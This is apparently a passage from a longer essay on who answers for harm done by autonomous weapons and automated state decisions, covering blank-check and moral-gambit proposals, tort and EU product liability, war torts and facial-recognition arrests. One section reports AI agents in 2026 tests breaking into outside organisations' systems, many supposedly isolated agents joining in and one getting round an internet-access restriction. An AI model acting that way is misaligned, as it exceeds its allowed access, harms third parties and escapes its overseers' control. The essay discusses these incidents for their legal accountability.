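A state could try to prevent both mistakes by deciding beforehand who will answer. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that someone of high military or political standing publicly accept responsibility for whatever an army's autonomous weapons do, even if this agreement is that person's only connection to a particular attack. They call this a "blank check". The holder gets the prestige of a high office and gives up some freedom in return.

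Champagne and Tonkens claim only that if a state uses such weapons, someone can accept responsibility for them in advance. They don't recommend using the weapons. They compare the arrangement to the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists because people agree on it. They concede that holding someone responsible for an act they had no part in is normally called scapegoating, but they consider the blank check fair because the person consents and knows the terms.

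People can agree to take on duties, including duties to explain, resign and pay, but they can't take on blame by agreement. A man who freely offers to serve his brother's prison sentence for burglary still did not break into the house. Agreement also can't change what a person knew. Someone who accepts responsibility in advance for an automated system's attacks therefore becomes answerable, and perhaps liable, for attacks she could not have foreseen, but she is not to blame for them.

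Politicians sometimes do something similar. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned within days. An official inquiry reported the following January that it would not be justified in blaming the government for the invasion. Few people concluded that his resignation had been a mistake. He had accepted that he should answer for a disaster in his department's field, which was a separate question from whether he was to blame for it.

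A minister who signs for a weapon she has not tried to understand is to blame for signing, even if the weapon never hits the wrong person. But her blame comes from the ordinary conditions rather than from the agreement, since she knew what she was signing and could have refused.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard object that schemes like the blank check attach responsibility to a job title and so invite scapegoating. They propose a "moral gambit", in which each person who designs, develops or deploys the weapon accepts individual responsibility for its effects, including those nobody could predict. Each also accepts praise or blame as a judgement on their own character. Nobody may order them to accept this responsibility. The army must give them systems that people can understand and a proper assessment of how predictable the weapon is. It must also set up ethical audits of the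 weapon and of the procedures for buying and deploying it.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill. With a lethal weapon, they argue, the person who accepts the gambit is betting with somebody else's life. Civilians are immune from attack, and even enemy soldiers, who are not, can expect that if they die it will be because someone meant to attack them and not because someone lost a bet. Weapons are classified by their purpose, so a drone built to disable radar stations counts as non-lethal even though it may kill a technician. Taddeo and Blanchard would require the army to reduce that risk as far as it can, but whoever accepts the gambit would still be betting with the technician's life.

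Suppose two officers accept the gambit for the same kind of drone, with the same information and equal care, and one drone kills a shepherd. If the risk was reasonable, the unlucky officer acted no worse than her colleague. If it was reckless, both are to blame, including the one whose drone harmed no one. In either case, accepting the gambit does not change whether they are to blame.

Still, the unlucky officer is in a different position from a stranger who reads about the shepherd in a newspaper. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a passer-by need not feel, and we would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. He should probably face the parents. An officer who accepts the gambit takes on something close to this, which is worth having even though it isn't guilt.

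It also has practical value, because the shepherd's family would know whom to ask. Filler argues that AI does not inherently create accountability gaps and that any gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. An army that sent out drones without naming anyone to answer for them would have made such a choice.

### One robot, several ways to pay

Courts have made people pay for harm that was not their fault since long before computers existed. The robot guard that stunned a cleaner because of the reflective stripe on her jacket shows how the rules differ. Suppose she fell, broke her wrist and lost two months' wages.

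- **Negligence.** The cleaner has to prove that somebody was careless and should have foreseen this kind of harm. The makers will say that nobody could have guessed what the robot had learned about stripes.
- **Vicarious liability.** An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If the night manager had switched off the robot's spoken warning to save himself some noise, the warehouse company would owe her damages even though its directors knew nothing about it.
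- **Strict liability.** The law could make whoever keeps such a robot pay for any injury it causes, however careful the keeper was. Many legal systems have a rule like this for dangerous animals. The cleaner would have to prove only that the robot stunned her and what that cost her.
- **Product liability.** The manufacturer pays if the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The cleaner need not show that anyone was careless in making it.

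Vicarious liability has the same weakness as command responsibility in war. A robot can't be negligent, so if the manager did his job properly, the company has nothing to be vicariously liable for.

Product liability has a different limit. A robot that stuns the wrong person once in every hundred alarms is probably defective. One that does so once in ten million alarms may be as safe as anyone can reasonably expect, and then the cleaner gets nothing from its maker, even though her injury is the same. Only strict liability in its plain form is sure to compensate her. The usual justification for making the warehouse owner pay, even if he is not to blame, is that he benefits from the robot and can insure against its mistakes, whereas she gets no benefit and had no say.

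### The European rules

Claims against manufacturers in the European Union are about to become easier. A directive adopted in 2024 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones, such as a robot sold in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale, so a manufacturer can't just say that the robot was fine when it left the factory. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively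 difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. These may be the most useful provisions for the cleaner, because only the robot's makers have the recordings of the jackets that misled it.

One defence, which is close to Matthias's argument, lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defence, but where it applies in full, the victims of an unforeseeable error could go uncompensated. The defence should not help the makers of the robot guard, because an engineer who watched the recordings with the question in mind could have noticed that the burglars kept wearing the same sort of jacket.

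The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover lost income on its own, so a driver wrongly dismissed by an app has no claim under it, nor does a benefit claimant sent a false debt notice. It also takes effect only through national law. If a country misses the deadline, the cleaner can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though judges there should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

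The European Commission had planned a second law for some of these other cases. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would still have required fault but made it easier to link that fault to the harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and would in some cases have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The dismissed driver therefore has to rely on national law and whatever explanation he can obtain under the data protection rules.

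### War torts

Armies present a harder case, because victims of war can rarely sue anyone. Ordinary law distinguishes crimes from torts, which are wrongs that oblige the wrongdoer to compensate the victim. A driver who hits a pedestrian may have to pay her whether or not a prosecutor could convict him. Rebecca Crootof's "war torts" would apply the same distinction to states. She argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of the law of war without anyone intending it or recklessly risking it. Prosecutors would then have nobody to charge, but under her proposal the state that used the weapon could still owe compensation.

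This resembles existing state responsibility, and she was partly trying to make a neglected duty usable. In 2022 she proposed, more radically, that states should pay for the harm they cause civilians in war even when the attack was lawful. The proposal covers all weapons, because a family that loses its house to a lawful artillery shell has the same need as one that loses it to an unlawful shell.

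The later version would greatly help the delivery driver's family. They would have to show only that the army's drone killed him and that he was a civilian. They would not need to know what the officer thought or which checks were feasible, and the army could no longer use good faith as a defense.

But the state would have a new reason to claim that the dead man was a courier after all. If it pays for every dead civilian and for no dead fighter, its cheapest defence is to claim that the dead were fighters, and it could use the drone's matching record as evidence. The family would need access to the files, and a tribunal would need the power to find them wrong. States would also have to agree to be sued, and armies that now choose when and how much to pay have little reason to want that.

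### When a payment becomes a price

A more general worry is that people who can pay for doing harm may come to feel entitled to do it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently decided they were now paying for her time.

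Companies can do the same calculation more coldly. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 robot guards, each of which wrongly stuns one person every ten years, so about 100 people are hurt each year. At €8,000 a victim, the firm owes €800,000 a year. If better sensors would end the mistakes for €500,000 a year, the firm will buy them. But if only half of the victims claim, it owes €400,000, which is less than the sensors cost, so it saves money by letting the mistakes continue. The problem is worse in war. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan often paid a few thousand dollars or less for a civilian's death, while a single Tomahawk missile costs around $2 million.

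These figures suggest that the payments are too low or too rare, and governments could raise them or make them more often. The Haifa fine might have worked if it had been twenty times larger. But larger payments would solve only part of the problem, because no sum equals the worth of a life and a rich state could afford almost any set amount.

Paying compensation shouldn't end the inquiry. A court can order a company to compensate a victim today and convict its director next year if the evidence supports it. Compensation also creates evidence. A firm that has paid 100 people for the same mistake can't claim to be unaware of it, so if it leaves the robots unchanged, it knowingly accepts the injuries. Making people pay without fault can therefore produce the knowledge that makes somebody blameworthy later, but only if the payments are on record. Settlements that require the victim to keep quiet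 prevent this.

### The AI agents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers themselves had to answer for actions that nobody had told their systems to take. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

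Nobody seems to have wanted the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published their own investigations the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had joined in. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its external cyber evaluations.

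That explanation was fast and fairly full compared with Robodebt's. It came within weeks, and the developers acknowledged that the agents were theirs. But it was largely voluntary. A developer might have been able to say nothing, at least until a victim traced the intrusion, and outside investigators generally depend on the developer for records. Acknowledging the agents is also different from agreeing to pay for what they did.

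By early October, inquiries had been reported but no penalties. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, which Axios reported had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

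A criminal charge would face the same difficulty as in the case of the officer's drone in war. The main American statute on computer fraud punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The agents have no intention that the law recognises, and as far as anyone has reported, no employee meant them to leave the test. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, worries that AI agents will hire people online who don't know that their errand is part of a crime, so even the person who carries it out would lack a guilty mind. He proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and strict liability offences for developers whose systems endanger the public.

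Krook's proposal goes further than compensation, which moves a loss from the victim to the company. A criminal conviction also condemns the developer, and condemning a careful developer would be the mistake Danaher feared. A fine for failing to report an incident or to isolate a test would be easier to defend, because it would punish the company for its own failure.

Civil claims look more promising. A misconfigured test is ordinary evidence of negligence, and the company would be vicariously liable for the employee who misconfigured it. The new European directive would help little because it compensates people, not businesses. The old English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) is a closer fit. The House of Lords held that a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless. He had brought something onto his land that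 was likely to do damage if it escaped, so he kept it at his own risk. Judges have been reluctant to extend that rule beyond land, but its reasoning applies fairly well to an agent that escapes from a test.

Developers also have less excuse after each incident. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got round a restriction on its internet access, and paused training of its most capable models. By then the company knew that its agents might get out of the environment it had put them in, whether or not it could have foreseen this in early July. A court that found nobody at fault for the first break-in could reasonably decide differently about the next one.

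All of these claims need a defendant, and it took a week to connect the agents in July with a company that was looking for the cause. An agent that pays for its own servers might have no owner left to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* recommends borrowing from maritime law. When a ship's owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did. A court might likewise seize an agent's funds or shut down its software. But a copied program, unlike a ship, may be worth nothing, so this would compensate victims only if the law required someone to deposit money or buy insurance before switching the agent on.

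## Which arguments about weapons hold in civilian life

Compulsory insurance would work much the same way whether a machine broke a cleaner's wrist or wiped a company's database. Other arguments about automation may be harder to apply to civilian cases, because philosophers and campaigners developed many of them for weapons. Those that depend on someone being killed may prove very little about an automated debt notice.

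### Control, review and intent

The argument from loss of control holds when nobody can predict what a system will do or stop it in time. An officer who has lost contact with her drone is in that position until it lands or runs out of fuel, but a welfare agency rarely is. If a program calculates debts and produces the letters, the agency can hold them for a few days while staff check a few hundred. Unlike an army, it can wait without giving an enemy an advantage. It can also test the program on old files before it sends any bills.

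The argument about nominal review is stronger in civilian life than in war. A crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds to decide, no matter who is in charge. An official deciding whether to cancel a benefit could have days, so if she gets 20 seconds, her employer chose that limit, usually to save money. She can also write to the claimant and ask what happened, whereas an intelligence analyst can't ask a suspected courier, because the question would warn a real one.

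Lack of criminal intent matters less outside war, because courts can undo a civilian harm that nobody intended. A judge can cancel a debt that no statute supports without considering officials' intent. Convicting an official of a crime is still about as hard as convicting a commander, because the prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty mind. The prosecutor could not infer one from unanswered complaints the way Michigan's agency inferred fraud from unanswered messages.

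### Many hands, with and without a chain of command

The problem of many hands already applies to civilian life, because Thompson first described it in government. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, stress that bureaucracies could produce responsibility gaps before they used machine learning. A caseworker who met claimants used to decide whether to believe an excuse. With software, much of that discretion has moved to the programmers who turn the statute into code and the analysts who choose the data. The public seldom sees their work, and some of them work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks, who described contractors in American states that could not or would not explain the mistakes in their welfare systems.

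An army's chain of command is an advantage here, because its records should show which officer launched the drone and who ordered her to. A claimant given an incorrect debt may have to deal with a tax office that supplied the income figure, a welfare agency that applied the rule and a company that wrote the program. Each can truthfully say that it did only part of the work. A deeming provision at least gives the claimant the name of an official.

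### Four gaps compared

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has gone wrong by treating the responsibility gap as a single problem. They distinguish four:

- A culpability gap exists when people cause harm but have a legitimate excuse, so that nobody deserves blame.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain to one another what they did and why. Their example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because a program made it.
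- A public accountability gap exists when officials don't have to explain themselves to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The first three concern what happens after a harm, and the fourth concerns what people do beforehand. The table applies these definitions to autonomous weapons and to administrative penalties such as debts, fines and benefit cuts.

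| Gap | Autonomous weapons | Administrative penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Possible, though probably rare. Even a well-tested weapon may meet conditions that no tester could foresee or reproduce. | Rarer still. Most programs apply rules that people wrote, and officials can test them on old files before anyone pays. |
| Moral accountability | Wide. The officer may not know why the drone matched this van, and the van's driver is dead, so he can't help to explain the mistake. | Narrower. A caseworker may not understand the figure on her screen, but somebody can usually recalculate it by hand and discuss it with the claimant. |
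| Public accountability | Wide. Military secrecy keeps the files from most courts, and the families may live in a country that the army is bombing. | Narrower on paper, because tribunals and ombudsmen can demand files. It widens when a contractor keeps the code or the claimant can't afford to appeal. |
| Active responsibility | Mainly a matter of pressure and training. Soldiers know that they must not kill civilians, but superiors may push them to trust the weapon. | Mainly a matter of not noticing. Someone who edits a template or joins two databases may not realise that she is helping to punish people. |

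The first row bears on Simpson and Müller's view that a culpability gap is acceptable if everyone has met a strict standard of care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what people are arguing about, since nobody knows whether engineers can set such a standard for AI as they do for bridges. The reply has some force against weapons. It has much less against a program that calculates debts, because the statute defines the right answer and an agency can count how often the program departs from it. (Fraud is harder, since no file records what a claimant meant to do.)

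The last row suggests that armies and agencies need different remedies. A soldier who knows the rules but gives in to her colonel needs protection so that she can refuse, while a database engineer may need someone to show him the letter that his program sends.

### Should a machine decide a person's fate?

Some people object to autonomous weapons even if somebody is responsible for every shot. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that such a weapon would violate human dignity even if it never hit the wrong person. On this view, anyone who takes a life must be able to understand its worth and what its loss means. A soldier may also hold back out of compassion, which a machine lacks. The weapon's developers have reduced its possible victims to data points, such as weight or heat, long before anyone decides whether a particular person should die.

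Much ordinary killing in war would also fail this test. For example, an artillery crew may never learn whom its shells hit. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that soldiers and police officers violate people's rights, sometimes egregiously, but argues that, unlike machines, they can also respect those rights.

Automated parking and speeding tickets make it difficult to extend the objection to civilian life. Few drivers feel insulted when a camera catches them, and most would not want an official to agonise over the fine. This is partly because the penalty is small, but it also matters what the decision implies about the person. A speeding ticket records how fast a car was travelling, whereas a finding of fraud is an accusation of lying, and the accused can reasonably expect her accuser to have considered whether she lied.

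The objection that automated systems reduce people to data points also applies to only some civilian decisions. Welfare statutes reduce people to their income, rent and number of children, but the benefit depends on those facts, and few claimants would prefer an official who ignored them and judged their characters. The objection therefore does not hold against a correct calculation of someone's housing allowance. But an unanswered message does not establish fraud, just as a warm shape in a doorway does not establish that a man is a lawful target. The objection seems to hold in civilian life where a system infers wrongdoing from a proxy of this kind and acts before the person can reply.

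### What war permits and offices do not

Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters, and even some civilian deaths are lawful if the attack was proportionate. A death alone therefore doesn't show that an army did wrong, and an investigator has to establish who was killed and what the attackers knew. A welfare agency has no such general permission to take people's money, so if it can't show that a claimant owed a debt, it should not have demanded payment.

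Secrecy also protects armies and their suppliers far more than it protects civilian agencies. Human Rights Watch notes that American defence contractors can avoid liability for harm done in combat under an exception meant partly to keep lawsuits from exposing secret weapon designs. Companies that score borrowers also claim secrecy, but a European judge can at least read the information they want to withhold.

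Appeals help the people who bring them and also alert officials to faults in a system. If a faulty program sends 10,000 people bills they don't owe and one in 50 appeals, the tribunal will see the same mistake 200 times, and each ruling will make it harder for the agency's officials to plead ignorance. People killed by a faulty weapon can't appeal, and although their relatives may complain, the army will often find the pattern of errors only if it looks for it.

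With the same 10,000 bills, an agency could also overlook a great deal of harm. It could refund the 200 people who won, change nothing and report that 98% of its bills went undisputed. The other 9,800 people paid or gave up, perhaps because they assumed the mistake was their own. Satellites could photograph the school ruined in the strike on Minab, but a wrong debt notice goes to only one person. So although responsibility is usually easier to assign in civilian cases once somebody investigates, fewer people are likely to demand an investigation.

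### Police and borders

Police officers and border guards fall between soldiers and benefits clerks because they may use force, but under much stricter rules than soldiers. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy fighter, but a police officer may not shoot a sleeping bank robber. Under the United Nations standards that Human Rights Watch sets out, police may use only force that is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and may kill only as a last resort to protect life.

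A weapon that recognised bank robbers perfectly would still be unfit for police work, because it would also have to judge whether a robber was about to hurt someone and whether he could be talked into putting down his gun. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine will ever do this as well as a person. It adds that people who face an armed machine may not know how to behave, and that the machine may mistake their fear for a threat.

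One researcher tested a model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against somebody travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would go forwards. With more data, it made the same mistake with greater confidence. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose experts interpret the main treaty on civil rights, has said that police must never use autonomous weapons against people at an assembly.

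The arguments about judgement and dignity are thus stronger against armed police drones than against military ones, yet the talks in Geneva may do little to restrict police use. The convention deals with armed conflict, and according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said the next two years' work would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers policing. Without one, states could restrict an army's use of a drone but leave a border force's use of the same model to national law. Such transfers are plausible. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of drone swarms for soldiers and rescue workers, warns that data, algorithms and categories move between military and civil uses.

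The best-documented current cases involve detention, and they are cases of automated scoring because officers acted on a face match. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, without any supporting evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. No court can restore the six months the Tennessee woman lost, and if her complaint is accurate, the police cannot blame the software for her arrest, because a match is only a reason to start checking.

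American immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search government databases for matches. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times since about June 2025. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* explains that the government first developed such tools for border crossings, where it limited how long it kept the data and let American citizens decline. According to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian summary of reporting by The Guardian and 404 Media, people can't refuse a scan, and some agents have ignored documents that contradicted the app's results. The app reportedly gave two different wrong names for one detained woman. The Department of Homeland Security says that the app is lawful, sets a high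 threshold for a match and searches only limited immigration databases.

A high threshold may not prevent false matches when the database is very large. 404 Media put the number of photographs at about 200 million. Suppose the app searched all of them and wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a billion. Somebody who was not in the database would still have about an 18% chance of matching a stranger (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^200,000,000). The error rate is invented, and searching fewer photographs would lower the risk. But an agent who treats a match as final proof of identity needs to know the real error rate, and an agent who saw the app give that woman two names already knew that it made mistakes.

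The app can also correct agents' mistakes. In a case described in IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*, agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old American citizen, while he searched his phone for a copy of his identity document. They then scanned his face, found that he was telling the truth and released him after about an hour. The scan seems to have ended a detention that the software did not cause. Still, the agents had dismissed what he told them and then accepted the same information from an app. If the app had returned someone else's name, he might have had great difficulty persuading them that it was wrong.

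Responsibility for such a mistake is not hard to assign, because agents chose whom to stop and their superiors decided what a match would prove. Getting a remedy is harder, because people facing deportation in the United States have no right to a lawyer at public expense and may be out of the country before anyone reviews the match. Border control can therefore act as quickly as an army while handling as many cases as a civilian agency.

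### Is a wrong fine really like a wrong strike?

A sceptic could accept all of this about guns and jail cells and still object to applying it to fines. Sparrow's argument depended on what an army owes to the people it kills. An agency that wrongly takes $40 from a driver owes him $40 and probably an apology, but it is hard to believe that he also needs someone to blame. Describing a billing error in language meant for discussing killing may exaggerate the wrong and persuade governments to give up useful automation.

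Human review of a million small penalties a year, at half an hour each, would occupy more than 250 full-time staff, who might do more good by answering appeals within a week. Officials who decide every case by hand also make mistakes, and some are prejudiced.

The sceptic is right that a human decision before a penalty notice goes out adds little when the penalty is small, follows from something a machine can measure, and takes effect only after any appeal is over. Speed camera fines come close to meeting these conditions.

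Many automatic penalties do harm that can't be reversed. An agency can refund the money five years later, but it can't restore the flat that a claimant lost when she missed the rent. Two mothers told the royal commission on Robodebt that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued the men for debts. A debt notice is much less likely to kill someone than a missile is, but an official who sends hundreds of thousands of them to people on benefits can expect that some recipients will be ill or desperate.

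The official is also responsible for more harm than any one claimant suffers. A thief who takes one dollar from each of a million bank accounts has stolen a million dollars, and he could not defend himself by pointing out that nobody lost much. Likewise, whoever approves a faulty rule makes one decision and answers for all of its effects. Philosophers disagree about whether enough small losses could ever be as bad as a death, but a tribunal can blame the official without settling that question.

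The amount of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much human judgement it needs, and when it starts to cause harm is often a better one. A $2,000 debt that stays on hold until a tribunal rules may do less damage than a $200 payment that doesn't arrive on the day the rent is due. In the second case, someone needs to contact the claimant before the payment is withheld.

### What armies could learn from administrative law

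In many countries an official who takes away a benefit or a licence has to give reasons, and courts tend to distrust reasons composed after somebody sues. An army could likewise require an officer to record her reasons before she launches an autonomous weapon. The record would state the kind of target, why the weapon's matching pattern was good evidence of it, what error rate she assumed, who else might be in the area and why she had no safer way to achieve her aim. An officer sending a drone after vans in a district with a flour mill would have to account for the mill's vans, and if she couldn't, she would discover the problem before the launch.

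The driver could never read this record, but his family or an investigator might. Secrecy is a real obstacle, but civilian institutions face it too. Britain already uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to represent people who are not allowed to see the evidence against them. A tribunal could read the full record and give the family a summary.

Each record would also need to name the person who made the decision. As with a deeming provision, the name would be of little use if that person had not seen the test results or could not have called off the launch.

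Ordinary computer logs may not be good enough for this. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that engineers keep such logs to fix faults, so the logs often can't prove who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. Their system, designed for groups of AI agents and robots, has every participant sign each command and seals the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. When something goes wrong, it reports separately whether a participant had a duty, whether it was breached, whether the breach changed the outcome, and what harm followed. It could therefore show that an officer skipped a check she should have made, but that the check would not have saved the driver.

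Du and Chen tested the system partly on their own benchmark. It would suit a war less well than a factory because it can't trace influences outside the recorded channel, such as a colonel's phone call telling the officer to hurry. Its most exact findings also depend on rerunning the same events without one of the commands, which is impossible with a battle.

Record-keeping can also become a formality. Longo describes how organisations turn a principle such as human control into checklists, logs and formal authorisations, which may show control on paper without helping anyone exercise judgement. An inspector could look for this by comparing many launch records. If 500 of them contain the same paragraph about civilian traffic, the officers probably didn't consider the traffic before each launch.

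Appeals are the hardest part of civilian practice for an army to copy. The person with the best reason to bring one is dead, so someone else would have to look for mistakes. An office outside the chain of command could investigate a random sample of strikes, compare its findings with the error rates in the launch records, and have the power to ground the weapon. If officers had assumed that two strikes in 100 would hit the wrong target and the office found eight in 100, they could no longer rely on the old figure for the next launch.
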